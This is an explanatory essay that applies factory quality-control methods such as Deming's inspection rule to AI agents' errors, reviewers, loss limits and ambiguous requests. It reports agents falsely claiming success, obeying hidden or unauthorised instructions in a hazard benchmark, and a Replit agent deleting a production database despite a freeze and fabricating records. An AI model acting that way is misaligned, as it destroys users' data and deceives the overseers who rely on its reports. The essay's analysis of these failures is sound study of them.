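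Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0 percent of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one, nearly fourteen times as many. In computer use the increase was about elevenfold. It is tempting to conclude that each mistake made the next one eleven to fourteen times as likely, but the same pattern can arise when no step affects any other. Suppose nine runs in ten are easy, with a 1 percent chance of error at each step, and one in ten is hard, with a 50 percent chance. Then

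error rate after a wrong step ≈ 43 percent
error rate after a correct step ≈ 3.6 percent

which is a twelvefold difference. A wrong step simply makes it more likely that the run is a hard one.

An experiment can separate the two explanations. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran one in *The Cost of Failure*, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a text simulation of household chores. The model succeeded in 40.1 percent of runs with no failed actions, and in 6.7 percent of runs where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40 percent of the text. They then paused unfinished runs and inserted failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length.

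So past failures cause later ones, but this effect is much smaller than the raw 33-point gap. It is also only part of the damage a real mistake can do, because an inserted failure leaves the house as it was, while an agent that misreads a currency or deletes a file has to continue from a worse position.

The owner should therefore count a run with twelve wrong steps as one defective output, since all twelve may have the same cause. The results also strengthen the case for checks during a run, since Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct on its own in 84 percent of failed software and computer-use runs.

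Automating such a check is difficult, but it apparently doesn't require an enormous model. None of six leading models could locate the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model for the purpose, and it did better. Using it to choose among several attempts at each task raised success on one computer-use benchmark from 81.8 to 90.2 percent.

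### Two reviews in a row

Suppose the company adds two AI reviewers, each of which misses 10 percent of defects. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If the misses have a correlation of r, then

both miss = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

where q is the chance that one reviewer misses a defect. With q at 0.1 and r at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5 percent. Put another way, a defect that gets past the first reviewer has a 55 percent chance of getting past the second, instead of 10 percent. The second reviewer removes less than half of what the first one left.

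A 10 percent miss rate is optimistic for difficult code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had written to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests. Every model accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong changes, even at its highest effort setting in the study. Two reviewers that each missed 45 percent of defects would both miss 20 percent if their errors were independent, and 33 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 changes the stricter tests may demand something that the original request did not.

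Studies report the correlation between reviewers less often than the miss rate, but some give enough data to calculate it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. The misses of Opus and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of about 0.31.

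The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because the two models differ. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52 percent, and the remaining gap with the mixed pair could be chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched each reviewer's comments to an answer key written in Korean, and Opus wrote 20 of its 30 first-round reviews in English.

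Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and reviewers examined 110 that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading by an OpenAI model blocked 10.7 percent of them, and eight readings blocked 30.0 percent. Eight independent readings would have blocked

1 − 0.893^8 ≈ 60 percent

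so repeated readings by one model mostly missed the same things. (They also blocked 16 percent of correct programs.) A stronger model from Haiku's own developer blocked only about 4 percent in eight readings, which looks like strong evidence that related models share blind spots. But when Dong counted every problem the reviewers mentioned, including those they considered minor, the related model commented on 59 percent of the defective programs and the OpenAI model on 35 percent. The related model also criticised more of the correct programs, so some of its extra comments were probably luck. Still, its low score came largely from its judgement of what was serious enough to block.

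The broadest comparison does support checking by unrelated models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and used a subset of them to check the answers. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from being checked by a model from a different family. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

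One possible reason is that newer models already check themselves while they work. Lu and colleagues saw signs of this in 96 percent of answers from the Qwen3 models. Any mistakes left in a finished answer are then ones the model has already missed, so asking it to look again is unlikely to help much.

Self-review can still catch errors. In an experiment in *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code, all with proven security flaws. They recognised 70 as vulnerable, so they could detect many flaws that they had failed to avoid while writing. Because every piece was vulnerable, the experiment doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

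Pairing a model with a different kind of check may catch more defects than pairing it with a different model. Dong also tested a model and an ordinary program on 140 faulty data items. The program, which applied rules from the data's documentation, caught 92 of the faults, and the model caught 65. Both missed the same 28, or 20 percent, when independence would predict 18 percent, so the correlation between their misses was only about 0.07. If two reviewers each missed 10 percent of defects, a correlation of 0.07 would let 1.6 percent through, compared with 3.8 percent at the 0.31 in Song's mixed pair.

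In another of Dong's experiments, the program flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with their sources, but none of the 25 in which somebody had falsified both the report and its sources so that they agreed. The model flagged 23 of those 25. For the company's reconciliations, the better second check is therefore a few lines of code to add up the totals and a model to check whether the entries make sense.

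### One repair for many errors

Defenders of factory methods can answer much of this by pointing out that correlated errors, though they make the defect rate harder to estimate, also make it much easier to reduce. In the case of the faulty document tool, one repair improved several kinds of work. Suppose 50 of the agent's 1,000 outputs last month were defective, and the owner checks 60 at random. The sample will contain three defects on average. If all 50 had separate causes, the owner could fix about three of them. If they all came from one faulty instruction, the owner would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example, and repairing the instruction could prevent all 50 next time.

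The circle mistake fits this reply well, because one sentence about the smallest enclosing circle in the specification might have prevented most of the shared failures. Ron and colleagues did not test this, however. Having the same agents rewrite the programs with that sentence added would be an easy and direct test of Deming's claim that most defects come from the system.

Dong tested a one-sentence change to the reviewer's instructions. Telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the number of defective programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. The change may have increased false alarms, and Dong could not establish that more programs worked after revision. One sentence can change many results at once, but someone has to check whether the results improve.

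The reply depends on somebody seeing the first defect. It works well for a mistake that the agent repeats and the owner can recognise, such as a missing renewal date. It doesn't work for a misreading that the agent and its AI reviewer share, because the reviewer will approve the summary and the company will have no recorded defect to analyse. People still need to read some of the outputs that the reviewers approved, even when the recorded defect rate is close to zero.

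A clean record also can't rule out other shared causes. Fixing the renewal clauses removes one source of linked errors, but if the company starts working with a new kind of contract, the agent may misunderstand all of those too.

### How a company could find out

The small company could estimate the correlation within its own groups of tasks. For each defect it finds in a random sample, the owner checks another output from the same group, such as another contract from the same supplier, and calculates

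ρ = (defect rate among these second outputs − overall defect rate) / (1 − overall defect rate)

If 5 percent of all summaries are defective, but the second summary in a pair is defective 24 percent of the time when the first is, the correlation, ρ, is 0.2. The owner should repeat this calculation with the summaries grouped by supplier, by document type and by the tool the agent used. The grouping with the highest correlation is the best place to look for a cause.

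To test whether two reviewers miss the same errors, the company could plant 200 errors in finished work and have both reviewers check everything. If each misses 40 and their misses are independent, about 8 errors should get past both. If 24 get past both, the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and the company should replace one reviewer with a different kind of check. The test also needs to include plenty of correct work, since a reviewer that objects to everything will never miss an error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so people should also read a random sample of the work that both reviewers passed.

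When the owner finds a cause, the company should test the factory side's reply separately by applying the repair to a randomly chosen half of the next month's tasks and comparing the two halves. If repairs regularly prevent defects in tasks other than the one that prompted them, and the correlation within groups falls from month to month, the company can treat linked errors as an ordinary factory problem. If a new misunderstanding spoils a whole group of tasks each month before anyone notices, the critics are right about that company's work, and more AI reviewers of the same kind won't help.

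## Can the cost of a bad error be estimated from past errors?

A company can't decide how much checking to pay for from the number of errors alone. It also needs to know what they cost. Deming had a simple rule for weighing the two. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one item, k2 the cost of letting a defective one through, and p the share of items that are defective. On average,

cost per item with inspection = k1
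cost per item without inspection = p × k2

Inspecting every item costs the same as inspecting none when the defect rate p equals k1/k2. Below that rate it is cheapest to inspect nothing, and above it to inspect everything. Inspecting a random half of the items costs halfway between the two, so a random sample never costs less than the cheaper option.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter for quality engineers, gives two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set that contained a bad one, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1 percent were defective. Only 0.015 percent were, so the tests wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them. A department store paid 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so checking every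 transaction would save money if more than 0.05 percent contained mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1 percent, so the store should have checked them all.

The rule covers one kind of part at a time and applies only if replacements are available. A defective part must always make the finished product fail its test, a sound part must never do so, and the factory must test every product before it leaves. The supplier's process must also be in statistical control, so a factory that otherwise inspects nothing must still inspect enough to know that the process is stable. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, reported in 1985 on several cases in which full inspection saved money, as the rule predicted. In several of these cases, better processes never made full inspection unnecessary, although Deming had hoped they eventually would.

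For agents, the condition that matters most is the final test. Because that test catches defects inside the factory, Deming's k2 is the cost of taking a television apart and repairing it there, which can't be much more than the price of a television. When an agent's work goes straight into use, k2 becomes the cost of an error that wasn't caught before use, which has no similar limit. Even for car parts, k2 is hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's rule "logically unimpeachable" except that most of the cost of accepting a defective part is damage to the company's reputation.

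### One escape in a thousand

Suppose a careful check costs the small company $20 of the owner's time, a missed defect costs $500, and 2 percent of the agent's outputs are defective. Checking saves money only if the defect rate is above 20/500, or 4 percent, so the owner should check nothing. Missed defects would cost an average of $10 per task, half the cost of a check.

Now suppose that one escape in 1,000 costs $1 million, perhaps because the agent wipes out the shop's customer and order records. Then

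average escape = 0.999 × $500 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 ≈ $1,500
threshold = $20 / $1,500 ≈ 1.3 percent

The defect rate of 2 percent is now above the threshold. Unchecked work costs $30 per task, and the owner should inspect everything.

The owner is unlikely to discover this from experience. A million-dollar escape happens about once in 50,000 unchecked tasks, or once in four years at 1,000 tasks a month. After a year the company has a record of about 240 escapes. There is a 79 percent chance that none of them was the expensive kind, in which case the average loss on record is $500. If one was, the average is about $4,700. A single year's record therefore can't give the true average of $1,500. To estimate it to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, the owner would need about 43,000 escapes, which would take nearly 180 years to accumulate.

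The rule also assumes that inspection finds every defect. An unchecked task costs $30 on average, and $20 of that comes from the rare disaster. A reviewer who catches every ordinary mistake but misses the disaster therefore saves only $10 for each $20 check.

### Averages that never settle

Real losses come in more than two sizes. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when rare, very large ones make up much of the total. The usual model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which

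chance that a loss exceeds x = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail index, measures how quickly larger losses become rare. If α is 2, a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely to be exceeded. If α is 1, it is half as likely.

We can sort the losses into bands, each covering losses twice as large as those in the band below. Losses in each band are 2^α times as rare as those in the band below. If α is 2, each band adds half as much to the mean as the previous one, and the total comes to 2m. If α is 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. The mean of a Pareto distribution is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

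No company can lose an infinite amount of money, so in practice an infinite expected loss means that the average of past losses keeps rising as the record gets longer. If α is 0.7, a record ten times as long will typically have an average about 2.7 times as high, because it is likely to include bigger losses.

Some real losses appear to have an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which come from failures of staff, systems and procedures. The estimates were below 1 for six of the eight lines of banking, but significantly below 1 for only two. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used incidents from 2008 to 2020 and found infinite-mean losses in nearly every business sector, which could make cyber risk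 hard to insure.

### Are agents' losses heavy-tailed?

Agents work inside the same computer systems and office procedures that produce those losses, so it would be surprising if losses from their errors had a much thinner tail. But nobody has the data to measure α for agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to price insurance for agents, states that histories of settled claims "do not yet exist" and uses 31 public cases to set the scale of losses in dollars. Public databases of AI incidents are little help, because they rarely if ever give the exact cost.

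That last observation comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report with more than thirty contributors from insurers, AI companies and universities. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger market for AI insurance. The report's findings are encouraging about how often things go wrong but discouraging about how severe the consequences are.

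AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, because incidents grew by about 100 percent a year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. The estimate is an index of incidents divided by an index of usage. The incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of matters such as banned accounts. The usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the volume of text processed, and business spending. The rate still fell in 44 of 45 variations that left out one or two of the data series.

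This is weak evidence about agents at work. It includes only three yearly data points, consumer chatbots dominate the usage figures, and a banned account may represent harm that the company prevented. The index also doesn't include the cost of each incident. Incidents per unit of use fell to about a fifth, so if the average incident became more than five times as expensive, the cost per unit of use rose. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that nothing about the distribution of losses can be inferred from their ratio.

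In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

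These are selected examples, several of them still allegations, and none involves an agent carrying out a long task. The largest recorded loss would also grow with the number of incidents even if AI had become no more dangerous. Their index of incidents nearly quadrupled in two years, which alone would make the largest loss nearly four times as large if α were 1 throughout. A rising maximum is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that the tail has become heavier.

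Under the heading "Signs of Thickening Tails", Trout and colleagues forecast only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the extreme ones. Their main structural reason is that three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, according to figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, so one faulty model could cause correlated errors at thousands of companies. They judge this risk low or manageable for now but expect it to grow quickly. It threatens insurers more than the small company, whose own loss doesn't grow when other companies suffer the same error.

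### Damage in a less orderly world

Past errors are a poor guide for another reason: how often an agent does damage depends heavily on what it runs into. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured this in September with 618 tasks in nine simulated apps. They kept each task and its correct result the same but planted up to four hazards around it:

- a message in which someone other than the user asks for a change to the task
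- an instruction hidden in a record that the agent has to read
- a request to alter something in an app the task doesn't involve
- an error message that leaves unclear whether an action went through

The averages for 16 models were as follows.

| | No hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| Runs with irreversible effects outside the task | 1.5% | 20.0% |
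| Runs with a false claim of success or of an action taken | 27.4% | 61.4% |

A company whose agent had worked only in tidy conditions would have seen irreversible side effects in one run out of 67, and would have had no reason to expect them in one run out of five in messier conditions. Good models also completed fewer tasks in the messier conditions. Claude Fable 5.1's completion rate fell from 96.6 to 56.0 percent, and that of GPT-6 Astra, which coped best, fell from 90.8 to 72.5 percent.

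The false claims also make the record of errors incomplete. Averaged across the models, agents claimed success in the final message of 81 percent of failed runs without any hazards and 88 percent of failed runs with all the hazards present. A company that compiles its error history from the agents' own reports will therefore leave out most errors.

Agents that received a message from an unauthorised person obeyed it in 46 percent of runs, and they did so about as often when it involved money or passwords as when the change was easy to reverse. That is alarming, but it suggests that a company could use harmless cases, which are common, to estimate how often its agent obeys such messages, and separately work out how much an expensive case would cost.

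Lia and Dipta designed the hazards themselves, and a task with all four is probably more hazardous than ordinary work. They recorded the kinds of damage but didn't estimate their cost, so the experiment can't show whether the losses would be heavy-tailed.

Severe cases have also happened outside the laboratory. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live one a business depends on, despite instructions to freeze all changes. It also fabricated about 4,000 records, which Trout and colleagues describe as an attempt to cover up the deletion. In 2026 an agent destroyed the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to the title of an entry in the OECD's tracker of AI incidents, which Xu and colleagues cite. Toyota's button for stopping the line would not have helped, because nobody could have reached it in time.

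A list of what each agent was able to delete would have shown how much it could destroy, but a long history of small coding mistakes would not have.

### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Defenders of the factory approach can answer that a company doesn't have to predict its worst loss if it can limit that loss. Factories do something similar when defects become too rare for sampling to find. Baudin imagines a supplier that has delivered a million parts with three defects and now delivers 1,000 a day. Without inspection, the next delivery has a 99.6 percent chance of being free of defects. The customer would have to inspect 260 of the 1,000 parts to raise that to 99.7 percent. Baudin prefers mistake-proofing, in which devices built into the production process block an error or catch it at once. These devices cover every part, add no labour and don't slow production.

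Permissions are the closest equivalent for an agent. The small company can give its agent an account that can read the customer database but not delete from it. It can have the agent test changes on a copy of the shop, and set the file system to keep deleted files for thirty days. It can also keep nightly backups under a separate account so the agent can't erase them. Telling the Replit agent to freeze all changes was not this kind of limit, because the agent could still make them.

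Suppose these measures reduce the worst possible loss from $1 million to $10,000, the cost of restoring last night's backup and re-entering a day's orders. Then

average escape = 0.999 × $500 + 0.001 × $10,000 ≈ $510
threshold = $20 / $510 ≈ 3.9 percent

and the owner can go back to inspecting nothing. The ceiling does for the agent what the final test did for the television maker. It also makes the owner's ignorance of the rare case much less important. If the disaster were ten times as common as assumed, the average escape would be only about $600, and the threshold 3.4 percent.

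A ceiling on losses also keeps the mean finite when the distribution has a heavy tail. In a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $100 and a tail index of 0.7, half of all losses are below $270, but the mean is infinite. If no loss can exceed $1 million, the mean is about $5,000, and if none can exceed $10,000, it is about $1,100. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions cutting off the distribution as one way for analysts to avoid an infinite mean. Cutting it off in the model does not limit the actual losses, but a company can limit them by removing the agent's power to delete.

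Xu and colleagues offer some support from 1,000 real runs by coding agents. They scored each action for risk and applied a control that reviewed or isolated a run when the expected saving was greater than the cost. This reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of runs by 72 percent. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but reviewed 51.3 percent of runs, compared with 18.8 percent for the control. More accurate insurance premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because insurance only changes who pays. However, the dollar amounts come from the researchers' own rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that these rules produced, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the size of the losses.

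The company can also direct its checks towards dangerous work. Suppose that only 20 of its 1,000 monthly tasks could possibly cause the million-dollar loss, and that the owner knows which ones. In the original example, without any ceiling, the monthly costs would be

check nothing: $30,000
check everything: $20,000
check only the 20 dangerous tasks: 20 × $20 + 980 × $10 = $10,200

Sorting tasks by what the agent can reach while doing them follows Deming's rule more closely than checking everything does, because the rule deals with one kind of part at a time. The owner can sort the tasks this way without any past errors to learn from.

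Estimating the chance of a disaster without past disasters is harder, but it can work. In the 1970s, insurers of nuclear power stations had very little data and estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. Trout and colleagues report that a later study found this estimate to be the right order of magnitude. Expert estimates can differ widely, though, and a government study from the same period had put the figure at one in 20,000 years. For agents, Trout and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers try to make the system cause as much harm as it can. The small company could let someone try this on a copy of its shop, then time how long the backup takes to restore.

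### Losses that permissions can't cap

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. If the agent may pay out up to $500 without approval and makes 200 payments before anyone looks, the company could lose $100,000. Repetition is a realistic danger. In the runs where Lia and Dipta planted only the unclear error message, 41 percent of the agents' mishandled responses made the same action take effect twice. The company therefore also needs a daily limit and someone to notice when the agent reaches it.

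Leaked data is a harder problem. An agent can cause a leak just by reading a customer list and sending it to the wrong person, and restoring a backup won't undo that. The company could prevent this by never letting one agent both read private records and write to outsiders, but an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders has to do both. Lia and Dipta did not test leaks, so their figures for irreversible damage leave out one of the hardest kinds to contain.

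Bad advice can cause a loss no matter how tightly an agent's permissions are restricted. Suppose an agent only writes a summary of a supplier contract, but the summary omits the automatic renewal. If the owner relies on it and misses the deadline to cancel, the company may owe another year's fees. Xu and colleagues multiply each action's risk by how irreversible it is, so under their formula an agent that only reads can't cause an insurable loss. That makes sense for a deleted database but not for a misread contract. The costly cases in the insurance report, from the refund policy to the lawsuit against Google, also involve what an AI system told people. Limits on deleting files or moving money would have prevented none of them.

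When an agent gives advice, the company has to consider how much is at stake in the decision. Suppose a missed renewal would cost $60,000, and reading the relevant clauses costs $20 of the owner's time. Deming's threshold is then 20/60,000, or one in 3,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent misses renewals less often than that, the owner would need about 9,000 checked summaries with no omissions. Those checks would cost $180,000 at $20 each, so the owner should read the clauses instead.

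## Can a defect be defined when the user has not said everything?

A contract summary that leaves out the renewal date is defective by almost anyone's standard. Suppose instead that the owner wanted the summary to help them decide whether to change suppliers, but didn't say so in the request. The summary gives every date and payment correctly but doesn't help with that decision. Whether it is defective depends on what quality means, and quality managers have never agreed on that.

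### Requirements or use

Philip Crosby, in *Quality Is Free* (1979), defined quality as "conformance to requirements". The summary meets that definition because it does everything the owner asked. Joseph Juran, who edited a standard handbook on quality control, preferred "fitness for use", which makes the summary defective.

David Garvin's *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?* (1984) sorted the competing definitions into five approaches. Applied to the contract summary, and using the short versions in UMass Lowell's *Definitions of Quality*, they are:

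- transcendent: excellence, which a good reader recognises without measuring it
- product-based: the amount of some attribute, such as the number of clauses the summary covers
- user-based: fitness for intended use, as in Juran
- manufacturing-based: conformance to specifications, as in Crosby
- value-based: quality in relation to price

These can conflict. A summary twice as long covers more clauses but may be useless to an owner with ten minutes before a call. Garvin also listed eight dimensions on which products compete, and conformance is only one of them. *How product quality dimensions relate to defining quality* (2002), a survey of quality managers, lists the others as performance, features, reliability, durability, serviceability, aesthetics and perceived quality.

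In an attempt to join the two sides, the international standard ISO 9000 keeps Crosby's word "requirements" but counts generally implied needs as well as stated ones. "Generally implied" means customary for the organisation and the people it deals with. This covers a bookkeeper's unstated expectation that the totals will add up, but it doesn't clearly cover the owner's private plan to change suppliers, which is less customary.

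Manufacturers can tolerate this dispute because they have to settle it only once per product. Designers ask Juran's question, what the customer needs, and turn the answer into a drawing with tolerances. Inspectors then need only Crosby's definition. If the specification costs $10,000 in engineers' time and the factory makes a million parts, that is one cent per part. With an agent, the owner has to answer Juran's question again for every new task, and an owner who spends an hour specifying one contract summary in the same detail could have used that hour to read the contract.

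### One instruction, two readings

Suppose many small companies use the same agent, and their bookkeepers all ask it for "last month's sales by customer". Seventy percent mean orders placed during the month, and the other 30 percent mean payments received. An agent that always reports orders follows the text of every request but gives 30 percent of the bookkeepers the wrong report. Its defect rate is zero by Crosby's definition and 30 percent by Juran's, and a control chart of either rate could look stable.

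The agent could ask. If a wrong guess costs $100 and a question costs $5 of the bookkeeper's time, asking pays when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Here the left side is 0.3 × $100 = $30, so the agent should ask. It should keep asking until the chance of a wrong guess drops to 5/100, or 5 percent. This is Deming's inspection rule applied to questions.

The sum assumes that the agent knows the request is ambiguous. An agent that can't tell has to choose between always asking and never asking. If one request in ten has two readings like these, a hundred requests cost

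always guess: 10 × $30 = $300
always ask: 100 × $5 = $500

so it is better never to ask. Always asking becomes the cheaper policy only when more than one request in six is ambiguous. Much therefore depends on how well agents recognise that something is missing.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a report from an access log. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, a precise request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. In another, the instruction no longer identified which source of sales data was authoritative. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

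A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and followed the constraints in the complete version, including any missing from the incomplete version. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version. All figures are percentages of runs.

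| Instructions | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Would succeed with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

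The last row illustrates the dispute between Crosby and Juran. When nobody stated the constraints, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but every finished task broke a rule that the user was supposed to care about. An inspector with only the written request would have passed all of them. The zero partly reflects the study's design, which gave agents tools that led to forbidden actions and then removed the warning. In one scheduling task, for example, the instructions omitted the ban on reading protected material. A new employee might have broken some of these rules too, though probably not all of them.

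Agents asked a question in only about 14 percent of the runs with missing information. Averaged over the six conditions, answers would have raised the success rate from about 20 to 29 percent. All of that gain comes from the runs in which agents asked, so answers would have raised the success rate in those runs by more than 60 percentage points. The estimate is generous because it assumes the user supplies everything missing and the agent performs as if it had known from the start. Even so, the agents' main problem seems to have been that they didn't ask.

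The harness affected how often agents asked questions more than the model did. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of incomplete runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. A company can therefore change how often its agent asks without waiting for a better model. It should also be careful about choosing an agent based on its record with clear tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five, on average, with incomplete ones. Huang and colleagues stopped every run after five minutes and did not test the strongest models now available, so current success rates may be higher.

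*Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier study of software tasks, also found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. When the instructions were incomplete, models performed up to 74 percent better if they could question the user.

Training can make agents better at noticing vague instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked about 85.6 percent of them. Across vague and clear instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask 83.95 percent of the time. Because the second figure is lower, the agent must have asked needlessly about more than 16 percent of the clear instructions. This is still far better than a fixed policy. With roughly these rates, an agent handling the hundred requests above, ten of them ambiguous, would cost about $160, against $300 for always guessing.

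Asking the user more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied agents that question a simulated user before they start coding. It found that performance often levels off or declines as the agent asks more questions, while the burden on the user increases. A question is useful only if the user can answer it and the answer affects the result. A shop owner who reports that the checkout page freezes can say which browser the customer used, but probably not which version of a code library is to blame.

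### Tests and maintainers

Software work has the most explicit standards of any agent work, because programmers write tests that a program can run. If defects can be defined in advance for any kind of agent work, it should be possible for software.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared automated tests with the judgement of the code's maintainers. METR, which evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

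Some of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, such as bad style or a failure to follow the project's standards. Others were more serious, because the change broke something else or did not solve the problem even though it passed the tests. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

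The maintainers were not perfectly reliable either. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68 percent. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent to adjust for the maintainers' rejections of these changes, and the adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models' changes passed the tests. But a factory whose inspectors rejected nearly a third of the parts it had previously accepted would fix its inspection process before using it to judge the parts.

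Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write the tests in these benchmarks to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR found little of this, with one wrongly rejected fix among 27 issues, perhaps because people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. The arrangement is also difficult to copy because the tests came with the human solution, so somebody had to solve the problem before there was a standard for judging the agent.

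Customer service has no such tests, and researchers who write a standard by hand often get it wrong. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. (These are the tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out.) A flawless agent marked wrong on all 24 would score 52 percent.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares that check with three others, two of them by AI models. The instructions to the models describe several ways a task can go wrong. The answer key may contradict the airline's written policy or depend on a result that the database does not return, or the customer's request may have several reasonable readings when the key accepts only one. The last fault is the same as in the sales report, except that here the person who wrote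 the standard missed the second reading. These were short tasks with a written policy, prepared by researchers who wanted to measure agents accurately, so a busy owner writing a one-line request is unlikely to do better.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. On this view, the standard is what the person wants, and an instruction is usually the best evidence of it.

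OpenAI's updated approach to interpreting requests is much closer to Juran than to Crosby. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sums it up as understanding what people want rather than following instructions word for word. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of a request. A model that remembered the bookkeeper's earlier questions about unpaid invoices might guess that "sales" meant payments.

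An agent can fail by guessing too freely at what the user wants as well as by being too literal, and a quality manager would have to count both kinds of failure. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage gives the example of an angry email that the user may later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but must not treat its own prediction as a decision the user has already made.

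In Mowshowitz's summary of the Spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the readings if it can, and otherwise ask or offer something safer. The sales report is an easy case because a second column for payments would satisfy everyone, so the agent doesn't need to ask. But if Henderson has two orders, an agent told to cancel "the Henderson order" can't cover both readings.

The Spec is less useful as a standard for inspectors. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach anyone how to handle difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Even an inspector who fully accepts the Spec has to find out what the bookkeeper wanted.

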